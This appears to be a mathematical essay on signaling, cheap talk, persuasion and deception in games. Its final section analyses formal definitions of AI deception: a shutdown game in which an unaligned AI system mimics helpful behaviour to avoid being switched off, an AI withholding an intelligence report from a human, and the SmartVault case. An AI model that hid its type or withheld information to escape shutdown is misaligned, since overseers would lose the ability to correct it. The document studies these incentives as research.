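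Some games have no neologism-proof equilibrium, including Crawford and Sobel's example at $b = 0.1$. In the equilibrium with two intervals, S could announce that V is above 0.633. If R believed this, it would choose 0.817, which S prefers to 0.65 exactly when V is above 0.633. An announcement that V is above 0.533 rules out the babbling equilibrium in the same way.

These announcements are credible only while they are unexpected. If R knew that S would make the announcement whenever the value was above 0.633, it would take "above 0.3" to mean between 0.3 and 0.633, and choose 0.467. S would then want to make the announcement for every value above about 0.54, so R could no longer take it literally. Farrell's test ignores this adjustment, which is a good reason not to reject an equilibrium just for failing it. The test still has some predictive value. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility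 in experimental cheap-talk games*, found that people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel propose a weaker test. An equilibrium passes if S would not want to prove that V is 0 when it is. S is biased upward, so R has little reason to doubt a claim that V is 0. At $b = 0.1$, S's ideal action when V is 0 is 0.1. With two intervals R chooses 0.15, which S prefers to the 0 that R would choose given proof. Under babbling R chooses 0.5, so S would rather prove that V is 0. Only the informative equilibrium passes. In the uniform example, the test selects the equilibrium with the most intervals at every level of bias.

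Robert Aumann raised a different doubt in 1990, about promises rather than reports. In his example, two players each choose c or d. They get 9 each if both choose c and 7 each if both choose d. If they choose differently, the one who chose c gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each player might promise to choose c. But a player who intends to choose d would make the same promise, because d yields 8 if the other player chooses c and only 7 otherwise. Aumann concluded that the promise conveys no information.

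In the running game, the same question is whether S would want R to believe that V is H even if V were L. S would at $t = 2$ but not at $t = 8$, which matches Farrell's conclusion. The objection is less decisive for promises, because a player who expects the other to choose c does best to keep the promise and get 9. S, by contrast, can't change V to fit what it said.

### Vague messages, lies and deception

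In equilibrium R knows S's strategy, so R learns from a message only that V is one of the values for which S sends it. If a seller calls everything above 0.3 "top quality", the appraiser understands "top quality" as "above 0.3". The seller can withhold detail but cannot make the appraiser overestimate quality on average. Partial conflict therefore makes messages less precise without making R's beliefs systematically wrong.

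The same equilibrium outcome can result from true or false statements. Sobel shows that S can produce every equilibrium outcome of Crawford and Sobel's game with true but incomplete statements, such as "V is above 0.3". But S could instead say "V is 1" whenever V is above 0.3, and R would respond identically, even though the statement would almost always be false. Sobel calls such fully expected exaggeration "puffery" and compares it to recommendation letters that overstate every candidate's abilities.

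When S randomizes, its messages may be true only if they are read as statements about probabilities. Suppose that at $t = g = 6$, S sends h in half the cases where V is L. Read as "V is H", h is then sometimes false, but "V is H with probability 57%" accurately describes what R can infer from it.

Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes the actual value of V. A message is deceptive if S could have sent another that brought R's beliefs closer to the truth. It is damaging if another message would have led R to a better choice, given the actual V. The definitions can come apart:

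| Message | Lie | Deceptive | Damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| S sends h when V is L, at $t=g=6$, lying half the time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S sends h when V is L, at $t=8$, with both labels reversed | Yes | No | No |
| S says "above 0.3" when V is 0.35, at $b=0.1$ | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, R chooses 0.65 but would have done better with 0.15, its response to "below 0.3". That message would not have improved R's beliefs, because it excludes the true value. R knows that whenever V is between 0.3 and 0.4, S's message will lead it to a worse choice than the other message would, but it still does better by listening to S than by ignoring it. Listening is also better in the first row, where R is right 70% of the time despite the lies.

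True statements can also mislead a receiver who takes them at face value. In an example by van Rooij and de Jaegher, an agent chooses between doing nothing, which is worth 0, and acting, which is worth −2, 3 or −2 in three equally likely states. An informer wants the agent to act in every state. In the first state, the informer truthfully says that the state is the first or second. An agent who accepts this without question expects to gain 0.5 from acting, but loses 2. An agent who knows what the informer wants will realize that the informer would say anything to get it to act, and will do nothing.

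The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* is about whether a misleading signal is still deceptive once receivers account for it. Its example is a predator that copies the mating flashes of its prey. If mates and predators flash equally often, a flash no longer makes either one more likely, so it doesn't move the receiver's beliefs in the wrong direction.

The signal may still be deceptive by Sobel's definition, which compares what it reveals with what another signal would have revealed. Suppose that $t = g = 6$ and S always sends h. R still thinks H is 40% likely and guesses L. If R would have taken l as proof that V is L, then sending h when V is L is deceptive, although it does R no harm. If R would have learned nothing from l either, sending h isn't deceptive. Sobel considers using R's initial beliefs as the baseline instead, but objects that this could classify a message as deceptive even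 when R's beliefs don't depend on what S says.

Deception can be defined in many ways because there are many reasonable ways to measure how far a belief is from the truth. In a talk announced by UC Irvine, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024), Sobel presented a family of definitions. Each definition has a corresponding class of receiver preferences, and a message is deceptive under that definition if and only if it harms every receiver with preferences in that class who hears it.

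## Changes to the game that make truthful signals pay

With costless messages and the default payoffs, S gains 4 whenever R believes a low-quality item is high-quality, so R ignores everything S sends. The six changes in the table make R respond to S's messages without altering $t$, $g$ or the probability of H. Each adds arrows or nodes to the diagram.

| Change | Added to the diagram | Patterns for S's decision | Expected utility, S / R |
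|---|---|---|---|
| A lie costs S at least 4 | $D_S$ → $U_S$ | Direct effect, signaling | 4.4 / 1 |
| S can buy a certificate for 4 | $D_S$ → $U_S$ | Direct effect, signaling | 2.8 / 1 |
| R sometimes learns V, and S pays a fine for lying | A node X for the result of the check, with V → X, X → $D_R$, X → $U_S$ and $D_S$ → $U_S$ | Direct effect, signaling | 4.4 / 1 |
| S can show V or stay silent, but can't lie | A node X for what R sees, with $D_S$ → X ← V and X → $D_R$ | Revealing-denying, signaling | 4.4 / 1 |
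| S and R play repeatedly | A copy of the game for each round, with arrows from past values and messages to later decisions | Signaling, revealing-denying | 4.4 / 1 per round |
| S commits to a reporting rule | A decision C, made before S sees V, that sets the rule and that R observes | Revealing-denying | 6.0 / 0.6 |

### Costly lies and costly signals

Suppose every false message reduces S's payoff by $c$, for example through guilt or legal risk. When V is L, S gets 2 from telling the truth and $6 - c$ from a believed lie. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium if $c$ is at least 4, or $g - t$ in general.

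The penalty for lying also gives h and l a fixed meaning, which rules out babbling. If R ignored the messages, S would tell the truth to avoid the penalty, and R would then do better by using them. When the penalty $c$ is above 4, honesty is the only equilibrium.

A penalty for lying, $c$, between 0 and 4 helps S but not R. In the only equilibrium, S sends h whenever V is H and in two thirds of the cases where V is L. After h, R is indifferent between guessing H and L, and guesses H with probability $c/4$. S's expected utility is $1.2 + 0.8c$, so it rises with $c$, while R's stays at 0.6 until $c$ reaches 4.

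A signal can also cost the same whether or not it is true. Suppose S can buy a certificate that says "high quality", and the issuer never inspects the item. S gains 8 from a guess of H if the item is good and 4 if it is bad. So at any price from 4 to 8, S can buy certificates only for good items, and R can trust them. S pays the price 40% of the time, so its expected payoff falls from 2.8 at a price of 4 to 1.2, the babbling payoff, at a price of 8.

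At $t = 0$, a guess of H is worth 6 to S whether the item is good or bad, so a price that deters S from buying the certificate for bad items also deters it from buying one for good items. The certificate can then distinguish good items from bad only if it costs less for good ones.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analyzed a market of this kind. Workers have a productivity of 1 or 2, and employers can't tell which. An amount $y$ of education costs a less productive worker $y$ and a more productive one $y/2$, and doesn't make either more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. Workers then choose either $y^*$ or no education at all. The less productive ones choose none if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and the more productive ones choose $y^*$ if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when

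$$1 < y^* < 2$$

Any threshold in this range separates the workers perfectly, so a higher one only wastes more effort. If the two types are equally common and education reveals nothing, everyone earns 1.5. With separation, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones get less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so everyone is worse off.

Two groups with the same abilities can also face different thresholds. In Spence's example, the threshold is 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. The more productive men are left with 1.45 and the more productive women with 1.05, although employers have no prejudice.

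Spence's market also has pooling equilibria, in which all workers choose the same education. Let $q$ be the share of less productive workers, so that average productivity is $2 - q$. If employers pay this average to anyone whose education falls short of a threshold, and the threshold is above $2q$, nobody studies. If they pay it only to workers who reach a threshold below $1 - q$, everybody studies to that level, and employers learn nothing about a worker's productivity from the education they require.

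In the diagram, productivity has an arrow to the worker's payoff only because it affects the cost of education, since the wage depends only on the employer's decision. If education cost everyone the same, the arrow would disappear and the fourth condition for signaling would fail. Spence concludes that education could never be an effective signal in that case. The one exception is a threshold of exactly 1, where both types are indifferent and the more productive workers might happen to be the ones who study, but WD strategies rule this out.

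### Beliefs after an unexpected signal

Suppose a certificate costs 5. In one equilibrium, S buys certificates only for good items, and in another, S never buys one because R would guess L even if it did. R never sees a certificate in the second equilibrium, so no evidence contradicts its belief that a certified item is probably bad.

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed tests for such beliefs in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). The best known is the intuitive criterion. Let $u^*(v)$ be what S gets in equilibrium when V is $v$. For an unexpected signal $s$, the test first finds the values of V for which S might not lose by sending it:

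$$J(s) = \{v : \max_a u_S(s, a, v) \ge u^*(v)\}$$

Here $a$ ranges over the actions that are best for R under some belief about V. R should then believe that V is in $J(s)$. The equilibrium fails the test if, for some value of V, S would gain by sending $s$ whichever best response R chose under such a belief.

If a certificate costs 5, S can get at most 1 by certifying a bad item, less than the 2 it gets in equilibrium. L is therefore not in $J(s)$, so R should take a certificate as proof of H. S would then get 3 instead of 0 by certifying a good item, so the equilibrium without certificates fails. If a certificate costs 3, S could get 3 by certifying a bad item, so the test can't exclude L and the equilibrium survives.

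According to Noldeke and van Damme (1990), the only equilibrium that passes in Spence's model is the separating one that is best for everyone. With Spence's numbers, its education threshold is 1, the lowest level that less productive workers have no reason to acquire.

This test also discards pooling equilibria that all workers prefer. If 20% of workers are less productive and nobody studies, everyone earns 1.8. In the best separating equilibrium, less productive workers get 1 and more productive ones get 1.5. Pooling fails the test because a less productive worker who took 0.3 units of education would get at most 1.7, which is less than 1.8, so employers should conclude that anyone who takes 0.3 is more productive. A more productive worker could then get 1.85 by taking 0.3.

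As with Farrell's credible announcements, this inference works only while the signal is rare. If every more productive worker chose an education level of 0.3, employers would pay only 1 to workers with no education. Less productive workers would then choose 0.3 too, so employers could no longer use it to tell the two groups apart. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against an equilibrium that is better for everyone.

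The test also does not rule out some wasteful equilibria. In one equilibrium of the job-market game Fox analyzes, everybody goes to university because the firm is less likely to hire non-graduates. Both hard-working and lazy workers would gain by not going if the firm would still hire them, so the test excludes neither type. The firm may therefore keep assuming that non-graduates are lazy.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list three other approaches. One assumes that the receiver observes signals with some noise, so that no signal is entirely unexpected. Another reduces the receiver's payoff when it observes a signal, which weakens threats based on what the receiver would believe after seeing one. The third derives the receiver's beliefs from how players learn before they reach equilibrium.

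### Refinements defined for MAIDs

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* adapts two older methods of excluding equilibria for use in MAIDs. A MAID subgame is a part of the diagram that agents can solve without knowing the decision rules or probabilities outside it. A profile is subgame perfect if it is an equilibrium in every subgame, which rules out threats that an agent wouldn't carry out.

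A MAID can have more subgames than the corresponding game tree. In one of the paper's examples, a taxi driver offers a ride at a full or discounted price, and the customer threatens to refuse the full price even though accepting it is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0. The tree has no smaller subgame that would exclude the threat, but the MAID does.

Subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria in the certificate game. As in the running game, each agent needs to know the other's decision rule to choose its own, so the only subgame containing either decision is the whole game.

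The other refinement, trembling-hand perfection, requires an equilibrium to be the limit of equilibria in which agents make mistakes with smaller and smaller probabilities. It would stop R from threatening a response that is bad for R whatever V is. But if S buys certificates by mistake equally often for good and bad items, a certified item is only 40% likely to be good, so R's guess of L is reasonable. The equilibrium without certificates therefore survives.

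An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it withstands at least one pattern of small mistakes, even if other patterns would upset it. For example, if S mistakenly bought certificates more often for good items, R would guess H after seeing a certificate, and S would start buying certificates on purpose. Cho and Kreps relate their tests to a stricter concept, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens's stability, which requires a set of equilibria to withstand every pattern of small mistakes. The MAID refinements therefore can't replace Cho and Kreps's test. The paper leaves open which reasoning patterns arise under each refinement.

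### Checking and fines

Suppose R learns V with probability $p$ after receiving the message but before guessing, and S pays a fine $F$ if it has lied. When V is L, a lie earns S $g$ if R doesn't find out. If R does find out, it guesses L, and S gets $t - F$. Honesty is an equilibrium if

$$(1-p)\,g + p\,(t - F) \le t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F \ge \frac{(1-p)(g-t)}{p}$$

The fine must be at least 12 if R learns V 25% of the time ($p = 1/4$), 36 if R learns it 10% of the time, and 396 if R learns it 1% of the time. If R learns V only after guessing, it can't correct its guess, so a lie is more profitable. The fine must then be at least $(g-t)/p$, which is 16 when $p = 1/4$.

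These figures are for an automatic fine. If R has to impose the fine and loses a little by doing so, subgame perfection becomes useful. Once R knows V and the message, it doesn't need to know S's rule to decide whether a fine is worth imposing, so that decision forms its own subgame. R never imposes the fine in that subgame, and S would anticipate this and lie.

Another difficulty arises if each check reduces R's utility, say by 0.1. If S were always honest, R would have no reason to check, and S could then lie safely. With a fine of 12, in one equilibrium S lies in about 7% of the cases where V is L, and R checks a quarter of the h messages it receives. R's expected utility is about 0.96, so the occasional lies reduce it only slightly.

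### Evidence that S can withhold but not fake

Suppose S can't lie, but can either show R the true value of V or stay silent, as when a seller opens the case or leaves it closed. If R guesses L after silence, S shows every good item, because it gets 8 by showing it and 0 by staying silent. With a bad item, S gets 2 either way. R therefore always learns V.

This is the only possible equilibrium outcome. If R ever guessed H after silence, S would stay silent about every bad item. A silent S would then have a good item at most 40% of the time, so R would guess L instead. The same reasoning applies at $t = 0$, where S gets 6 by showing a good item and nothing otherwise.

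Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It also works when quality has several levels. Suppose quality is equally likely to be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, R reports the average quality it expects, and S wants that report to be high. If S always stayed silent, R would report 3/8, so S would do better to show items of quality 1/2 and 3/4. R would then take silence to mean 0 or 1/4 and report 1/8, so S would show items of quality 1/4 too, and R would conclude that any item S doesn't show has quality 0.

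In the diagram, R sees X, which is either V or nothing. S's decision and V both affect X, so the graph contains revealing-denying. It also contains signaling, even at $t = 0$, when V has no arrow to $U_S$, because the path V → X → $D_R$ → $U_S$ meets the fourth condition. V matters to S because it determines what R would see.

If S doesn't know V, only revealing-denying remains. S still opens the case under the default payoffs, because it expects 4.4 if R looks inside and 1.2 if R doesn't.

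Full disclosure can fail for several reasons:

- **R already makes the guess S wants.** If H had a probability of 0.6, R would guess H without any message. S could then stay silent about every item, and R would be right only 60% of the time.
- **S may have no evidence.** If S lacks proof for a quarter of good items, R guesses L for these and is wrong 10% of the time overall.
- **Showing V is too expensive.** S stays silent about good items if showing them costs more than 8.
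- **S wants R to be wrong.** In the zero-sum version of the game, S stays silent about good items if R guesses L after silence, and about bad items if R guesses H. No single interpretation of silence gets S to show both.

### Repeated dealings

Spence notes that job applicants are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, so the cost of signaling has to keep their signals honest. A seller who meets the same appraiser every month could rely on reputation instead.

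Suppose S and R play the running game repeatedly, with a new item each time, and R learns V after each guess. R believes S until S lies, and then ignores it for good. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. It can also represent the probability that there will be another round. S expects 4.4 per round while R believes it and 1.2 afterwards, so a lie gains it 4 now and loses it 3.2 in every later round. Honesty requires

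$$4 \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \times 3.2, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \ge \frac{4}{7.2} = \frac{5}{9}$$

In general, as long as H is the less likely value,

$$\delta \ge \frac{g-t}{(g-t) + P(\mathrm{H})\,(t+g)}$$

The probability of H matters here, although it didn't in a single round. If good items are rare, S gains less from R's trust, so it has less to lose by lying. If that probability is 0.2, $\delta$ would have to be at least 5/7.

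Losing R's trust works like a fine on S. If R learns V after guessing in only a quarter of the rounds, $\delta$ has to be at least 5/6. At that value, R's future trust is worth 16 to S, the same as the fine required when R learns V equally often.

In the diagram, S's message in one round affects how it reports in the next, and R uses that next report to learn about the next item. This has the structure of revealing-denying, because S prevents R from learning about the next item by lying in the current round.

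This kind of trust also requires uncertainty about which round is last. If both agents knew, S would lie in that round, and R would ignore the message. S would then have nothing to lose by lying in the round before, and so on back to the first.

### Binding the sender to a rule

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, describe lying costs, repeated interactions and verifiable information as ways to give an agent some power to commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, assume full commitment, meaning that S chooses a reporting rule before learning V, R sees the rule, and S can't depart from it later. Little (2023) uses "persuasion" for any attempt to make a receiver's beliefs or behavior more favorable, but Kamenica (2019) limits it to influencing behavior by providing information rather than incentives such as payments or threats.

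If S commits to honesty, it gets 4.4, but it can do better. Suppose it always reports h when V is H, and also reports h in a share $x$ of the cases where V is L. R is willing to guess H after h as long as

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6x} \ge \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad x \le \frac{2}{3}$$

S gains from every bad item that R takes for a good one, so it chooses $x = 2/3$. R sees h 80% of the time and guesses H, although only 40% of items are good. S's expected utility is

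$$0.4 \times 8 + 0.6\left(\tfrac{2}{3} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2\right) = 6.0$$

R is right half the time after h and always after l, so it is right 60% of the time overall, the same as if it ignored S. At exactly 2/3, R is indifferent between its guesses after h, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it does what S prefers. If R did not, S could lie slightly less often and still get almost 6.0.

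In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants. The judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if the judge acquitted everyone.

They also give a geometric method for finding the best rule. Let $\mu$ be R's belief that V is H, and let $v(\mu)$ be S's expected utility when R holds that belief and guesses accordingly:

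$$v(\mu) = \begin{cases} 2 - 2\mu & \text{if } \mu < 1/2 \\ 6 + 2\mu & \text{if } \mu \ge 1/2 \end{cases}$$

As in the reform game, commitment lets S use a sloping line between two points on the graph of $v$, and S's expected payoff is the line's height at R's initial belief. The best line runs from 2 at $\mu = 0$ to 7 at $\mu = 1/2$, so S gets 6.0 at $\mu = 0.4$.

Commitment replaces signaling with revealing-denying. S chooses its messaging rule, C, before it sees V, so no arrow runs from V to C. The message becomes a chance event that depends on V and C, as if S had chosen the accuracy of an instrument that measures V.

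Making S honest works only if R knows about it before choosing its own decision rule. Hammond and colleagues distinguish between fixing an agent's decision rule before the others choose theirs and changing its behavior afterwards. Suppose an outside authority makes S honest. If R knows this when choosing its rule, it believes the messages and S gets 4.4, but S gets 1.2 if R has already decided to ignore them.

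Because R sees the rule, it no longer has to work out what S is doing, and its decision forms a subgame. R might threaten to ignore all messages unless S commits to full honesty, and if S believed this, it would choose honesty and get 4.4. Subgame perfection rules out this threat because, if S committed to lying in 60% of the cases where V is L, R would still do better by listening to the messages than by ignoring them.

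Partial commitment can be enough. In the model by Lipnowski and colleagues, S announces a rule that applies only with a certain probability, called credibility. Otherwise, S sees V and sends whatever it likes. In the running game, S can still get 6.0 if credibility is at least 1/3, by announcing a more honest rule to offset the lies it will tell when the rule doesn't apply. At exactly 1/3, the announced rule must be completely honest. Below 1/3, even with an honest rule, S would lie in more than two thirds of the cases where V is L, so R ignores the signal and S's payoff falls to 1.2.

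Lipnowski and colleagues find that such collapses are common, and that R can gain when S is less credible. In their example, a country's leader commissions a central bank report to encourage a firm to invest. If the report is fully credible, the firm invests 1.5 on average and makes 1/4, no more than it would without the report. If its credibility is 2/3, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to convince the firm, which then invests 4/3 on average and makes 1/3.

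### Learned rules and receivers who bargain

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn how to send and use messages by trial and error. In its Markov signaling games, S sees the full state of an environment and R sees only part of it. In each round, S sends a message and R takes an action that affects both agents' rewards and the next state. The message doesn't directly affect the rewards or the next state.

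Learning agents easily end up babbling because S's messages are almost random early in training. R learns to ignore them, and S then has no reason to make them informative. Standard learning methods also treat S's message like any other action and leave out how a change in S's rule affects R's choice. The paper corrects this with a "signaling gradient", which includes that effect in the calculation S uses to improve its rule.

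S also has to keep its messages worth following. For a one-shot game with messages that recommend actions, this requires

$$\sum_v P(v)\,\sigma_S(a \mid v)\,\big[u_R(a, v) - u_R(a', v)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } a, a'$$

In the running game, this condition for a recommendation of H is $0.4 - 0.6x \ge 0$, so $x$ can again be at most two thirds. In theory, S never needs more messages than R has actions. Lin and colleagues argue that limiting S to that many messages is a poor choice for learning agents, because R can then only obey a recommendation or ignore it, and occasional bad recommendations lead it to ignore them all. They allow more messages and less predictable responses, and report that their method works in two test environments, one about recommendation letters and one about reaching goals.

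Receivers may also be able to commit. Gan, Ghosh and Teh (2024), in *Persuading a Credible Agent*, consider an R that reports its preferences and must then act as if the report were true, perhaps to protect its reputation. They show that S may do arbitrarily worse if it insists on a procedure that makes R report truthfully. The best procedure may need four steps: S gives R some information, R makes a non-binding report, R makes a binding one, and S sends its final message.

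Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, point out that S has two advantages in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, knowing V and proposing the rule. We can measure each one separately in the running game. If R could propose first and commit to ignoring S unless S is fully honest, S would accept and get 4.4. Knowing V therefore raises S's payoff by 3.2 over babbling, and proposing first adds another 1.6.

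If neither side can impose a rule, they may bargain. The outcome without agreement is babbling, which gives S 1.2 and R 0.6. If S lies in a share $x$ of the cases where V is L, up to two thirds, S gets $4.4 + 2.4x$ and R gets $1 - 0.6x$. John Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains over babbling:

$$(3.2 + 2.4x)(0.4 - 0.6x)$$

This product is highest at $x = 0$, so the agents agree on full honesty. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. S then lies in one sixth of the cases where V is L, and gets 4.8 while R gets 0.9. R does better under either solution than when S dictates the rule.

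*Information Bargaining* tests its framework by having two language models, GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1, solve persuasion and bargaining problems, after checking the models on standard problems with known answers. Their solutions agree with the framework, which supports the calculations but is weaker evidence that receivers would bargain. The paper predicts that receivers will bargain when they know S's payoffs and S cannot make its first proposal final.

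## Defining incentives to signal and to deceive by a counterfactual test

The running game contains the signaling pattern at every $t$ above 0, even at the default payoffs, where R ignores S's messages. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) proposed a test that also uses the payoffs and a particular equilibrium. It compares the game with a counterfactual version in which R observes V directly. They wanted a definition for artificial agents that doesn't depend on what the agent believes or intends.

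### Incentives to influence, signal and deceive

Suppose S and R are playing an equilibrium $\sigma = (\sigma_S, \sigma_R)$. S has an incentive to influence R's decision if some other strategy $\sigma_S'$ would be worse for S while R's strategy stays fixed, and R would decide differently if it responded optimally to $\sigma_S'$:

$$\sigma_S' \notin BR(\sigma_R) \quad\text{and}\quad D_R(\sigma_S', \sigma_R') \neq D_R(\sigma)\ \text{ for every } \sigma_R' \in BR(\sigma_S')$$

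Here $BR$ is the set of best responses, and $D_R(\sigma)$ is R's decision when the agents play $\sigma$. S has an incentive to signal V to R if two conditions hold:

1. S has an incentive to influence R's decision at this equilibrium.
2. S has no such incentive at any equilibrium of the counterfactual game, in which R also observes V.

The second condition ensures that S influences R only through what R knows about V. S has an incentive to deceive R about V if S has an incentive to signal V and R decides differently from how R would if R saw V while S kept the same strategy.

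In the running game with $t = 2$ and $g = 1$, consider the equilibrium in which S is honest and R believes it. S would do worse by always sending h, because it would get 1 instead of 2 when V is L. R would then learn nothing and always guess L, so S has an incentive to influence R. If R saw V, it would guess correctly whatever S sent, so S has an incentive to signal V. R already guesses as it would if it saw V, so S has no incentive to deceive.

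At the default $g = 6$, R guesses L whatever it sees and every strategy gives S the same payoff, so S has no incentive to influence, signal or deceive. The test therefore avoids the pattern's false positive here. But the result is the same for the babbling equilibrium at $g = 1$, so it depends on which equilibrium the agents play.

### The shutdown game

Ward and colleagues illustrate the test with a version of a game by Cho and Kreps. S is an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences. It knows its type and chooses whether to help humans. R is a human who sees this choice, but not the type, and decides whether to shut S down. S gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. It also gains 1 if it does what its type prefers and loses 1 if it doesn't. R gets 1 for leaving an aligned system on or shutting an unaligned one down, and −1 otherwise.

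| S's type and action | S's payoff if left on | S's payoff if shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, helps | 11 | −9 |
| Aligned, doesn't help | 9 | −11 |
| Unaligned, helps | 9 | −11 |
| Unaligned, doesn't help | 11 | −9 |

In one equilibrium, S always helps, and R shuts S down only if S doesn't help. R therefore always leaves S on and gets 0 on average. If R saw S's type, R would get 1 every time.

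If S instead helped only when aligned, R would shut down every unaligned system and S's average payoff would fall from 10 to 1, so S has an incentive to influence R. This influence disappears if R sees S's type, because R then ignores what S does, so S also has an incentive to signal its type. Finally, S has an incentive to deceive R, because R would shut down unaligned systems if it could recognize them.

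S has an incentive to signal here even though its action reveals nothing about its type, because the definition also covers a motive to withhold information, as Ward and colleagues point out. An incentive to signal in their sense is a motive to control what R learns, whether by informing R or by keeping it ignorant.

When half of systems are aligned, R is indifferent between shutting S down and leaving it running, and this equilibrium requires R to leave it running. If only 49% were aligned, R would shut down an S that always helped.

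### Truthful policies

A policy for S is truthful about V if R, responding optimally, acts as it would if it had observed V. A policy that reports V with the labels reversed therefore also counts as truthful.

Ward and colleagues prove three main results about these definitions. First, no agent has an incentive to signal V to an R that already observes V at every decision. The counterfactual game is then identical to the original, so S can't have an incentive to influence R in one but not the other.

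Second, in a two-player game where S has an incentive to signal V, S has an incentive to deceive R if and only if its policy is not truthful. This equivalence can fail when S has no incentive to signal. At the default payoffs, for example, S has no incentive to signal and therefore none to deceive, yet its policy isn't truthful, because R guesses L even when V is H. With more than two players, a policy is truthful only if R acts as though it saw V however the other players best respond. S's policy may therefore not be truthful even when S has no incentive to deceive at the equilibrium in question.

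The third result is that a truthful policy gives R the highest utility if S affects R's payoff only through R's decision. The paper states this condition as a statistical independence, requiring that S's action carry no further information about R's payoff once R's decision is given. It argues that the shutdown game meets the condition because no path from $D_S$ to $U_R$ avoids $D_R$. But the path $D_S$ ← V → $U_R$ avoids $D_R$, and this path makes signaling possible. For example, if S helps only when aligned and R leaves every system on, S's action reveals exactly what payoff R will get. The condition should instead be that no *directed* path from $D_S$ to $U_R$ avoids $D_R$, which is true in this game.

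The result also requires that S has nothing else useful to tell R. Suppose S knows the results of two fair coin flips and can send only one of them. R earns 1 for guessing the first flip correctly and 3 for guessing the second. If S truthfully reports the first, R expects $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$. If S reports the second, its policy is no longer truthful about the first, but R expects $0.5 + 3 = 3.5$. The proof doesn't account for this case because it compares R's payoff under each policy only with what R would get under the same policy if it also saw V. In the running game and the shutdown game, V is all S knows, so the conclusion holds.

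### Hiding a report that S has not read

S can have an incentive to signal something it doesn't know. In another of the paper's examples, an AI system (S) and a human (R) are part of a nuclear command system. An intelligence report predicts an incoming attack with probability $p$. S can't read the report but decides whether R receives it, and R then decides whether to launch missiles. S gets 1 if R doesn't launch and −1 if R does. R gets 1 for launching when the report predicts an attack or not launching when it doesn't, and −1 otherwise.

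| | $p = 0.7$, S reveals | $p = 0.7$, S denies | $p = 0.3$, S reveals | $p = 0.3$, S denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often R launches | 70% | 100% | 30% | Never |
| S's expected utility | −0.4 | −1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| R's expected utility | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

At $p = 0.7$, R would always launch without the report, so S reveals it to prevent some launches. S has an incentive to signal because denying the report would change what R does, but would have no effect if R had its own copy. S has no incentive to deceive, because R acts on the truth. At $p = 0.3$, R would never launch without the report, so S denies it. R would launch 30% of the time if it saw the report, so S has an incentive to deceive R about the report's contents, even though S has never seen them.

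The path analysis classifies this as revealing-denying, not signaling, because no arrow runs into $D_S$. The counterfactual test treats the two patterns alike because S changes what R knows in both.

Ward and colleagues say that S has an incentive to deceive at every equilibrium when $p$ is below 0.5. This claim requires ruling out some equilibria. If S never reveals the report, R could plan to ignore it even if the report predicted an attack, since R would never have to follow through. S would then be indifferent between revealing and denying, and would have no incentive to influence R. Trembling-hand perfection excludes this equilibrium, because S would occasionally reveal the report by mistake, and R would then do better to act on it.

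### The SmartVault

The two approaches differ most sharply on an example adapted from Paul Christiano. A diamond is either in a vault or not, with equal probability. An AI system (S) knows which, and a human (R) must say whether the diamond is there. S can state plainly where the diamond is, or make an accurate prediction in coordinates too precise for R to understand. S gets 1 for the accurate prediction and 0 for the plain statement. R gets 1 for a correct answer.

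S always makes the accurate prediction, so R can only guess and is right half the time. If S spoke plainly, it would lose its reward and R would always be right, so S has an incentive to influence R. If R could see into the vault, S would have no influence. S therefore has an incentive both to signal the diamond's location and to deceive R about it.

But S's utility doesn't depend on what R does, so there is no path from $D_R$ to $U_S$ and the signaling pattern is absent. S's decision affects its utility only directly, so S would make the same prediction if R did not exist.

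The counterfactual test finds an incentive here because it doesn't require the two parts of an influence incentive to be connected. A plain statement is worse for S and changes R's answer, but the change in R's answer isn't what makes it worse for S. Ward and colleagues recognize this and describe the example as deception by side effect. Including such cases may be sensible if the aim is to guarantee that a system leaves nobody misinformed, but the path analysis is a better account of S's motive.

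The example also depends on how the model represents incomprehensible coordinates. The accurate prediction is a single action, the same whether or not the diamond is in the vault, so R cannot learn from it where the diamond is. If S instead had a different set of coordinates for each case, an R that knew S's strategy could work out the location from them, and S would be truthful.

### What each approach gets wrong

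| Game and equilibrium | Signaling pattern | Incentive to signal | Incentive to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running game, $t=2$, $g=1$, S honest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Running game, $t=2$, $g=6$, R always guesses L | Yes | No | No |
| Running game, $t=g=6$, S sends h for half of low-quality items | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown game, S always helps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence report, $p=0.7$, S reveals | No | Yes | No |
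| Intelligence report, $p=0.3$, S denies | No | Yes | Yes |
| SmartVault | No | Yes | Yes |

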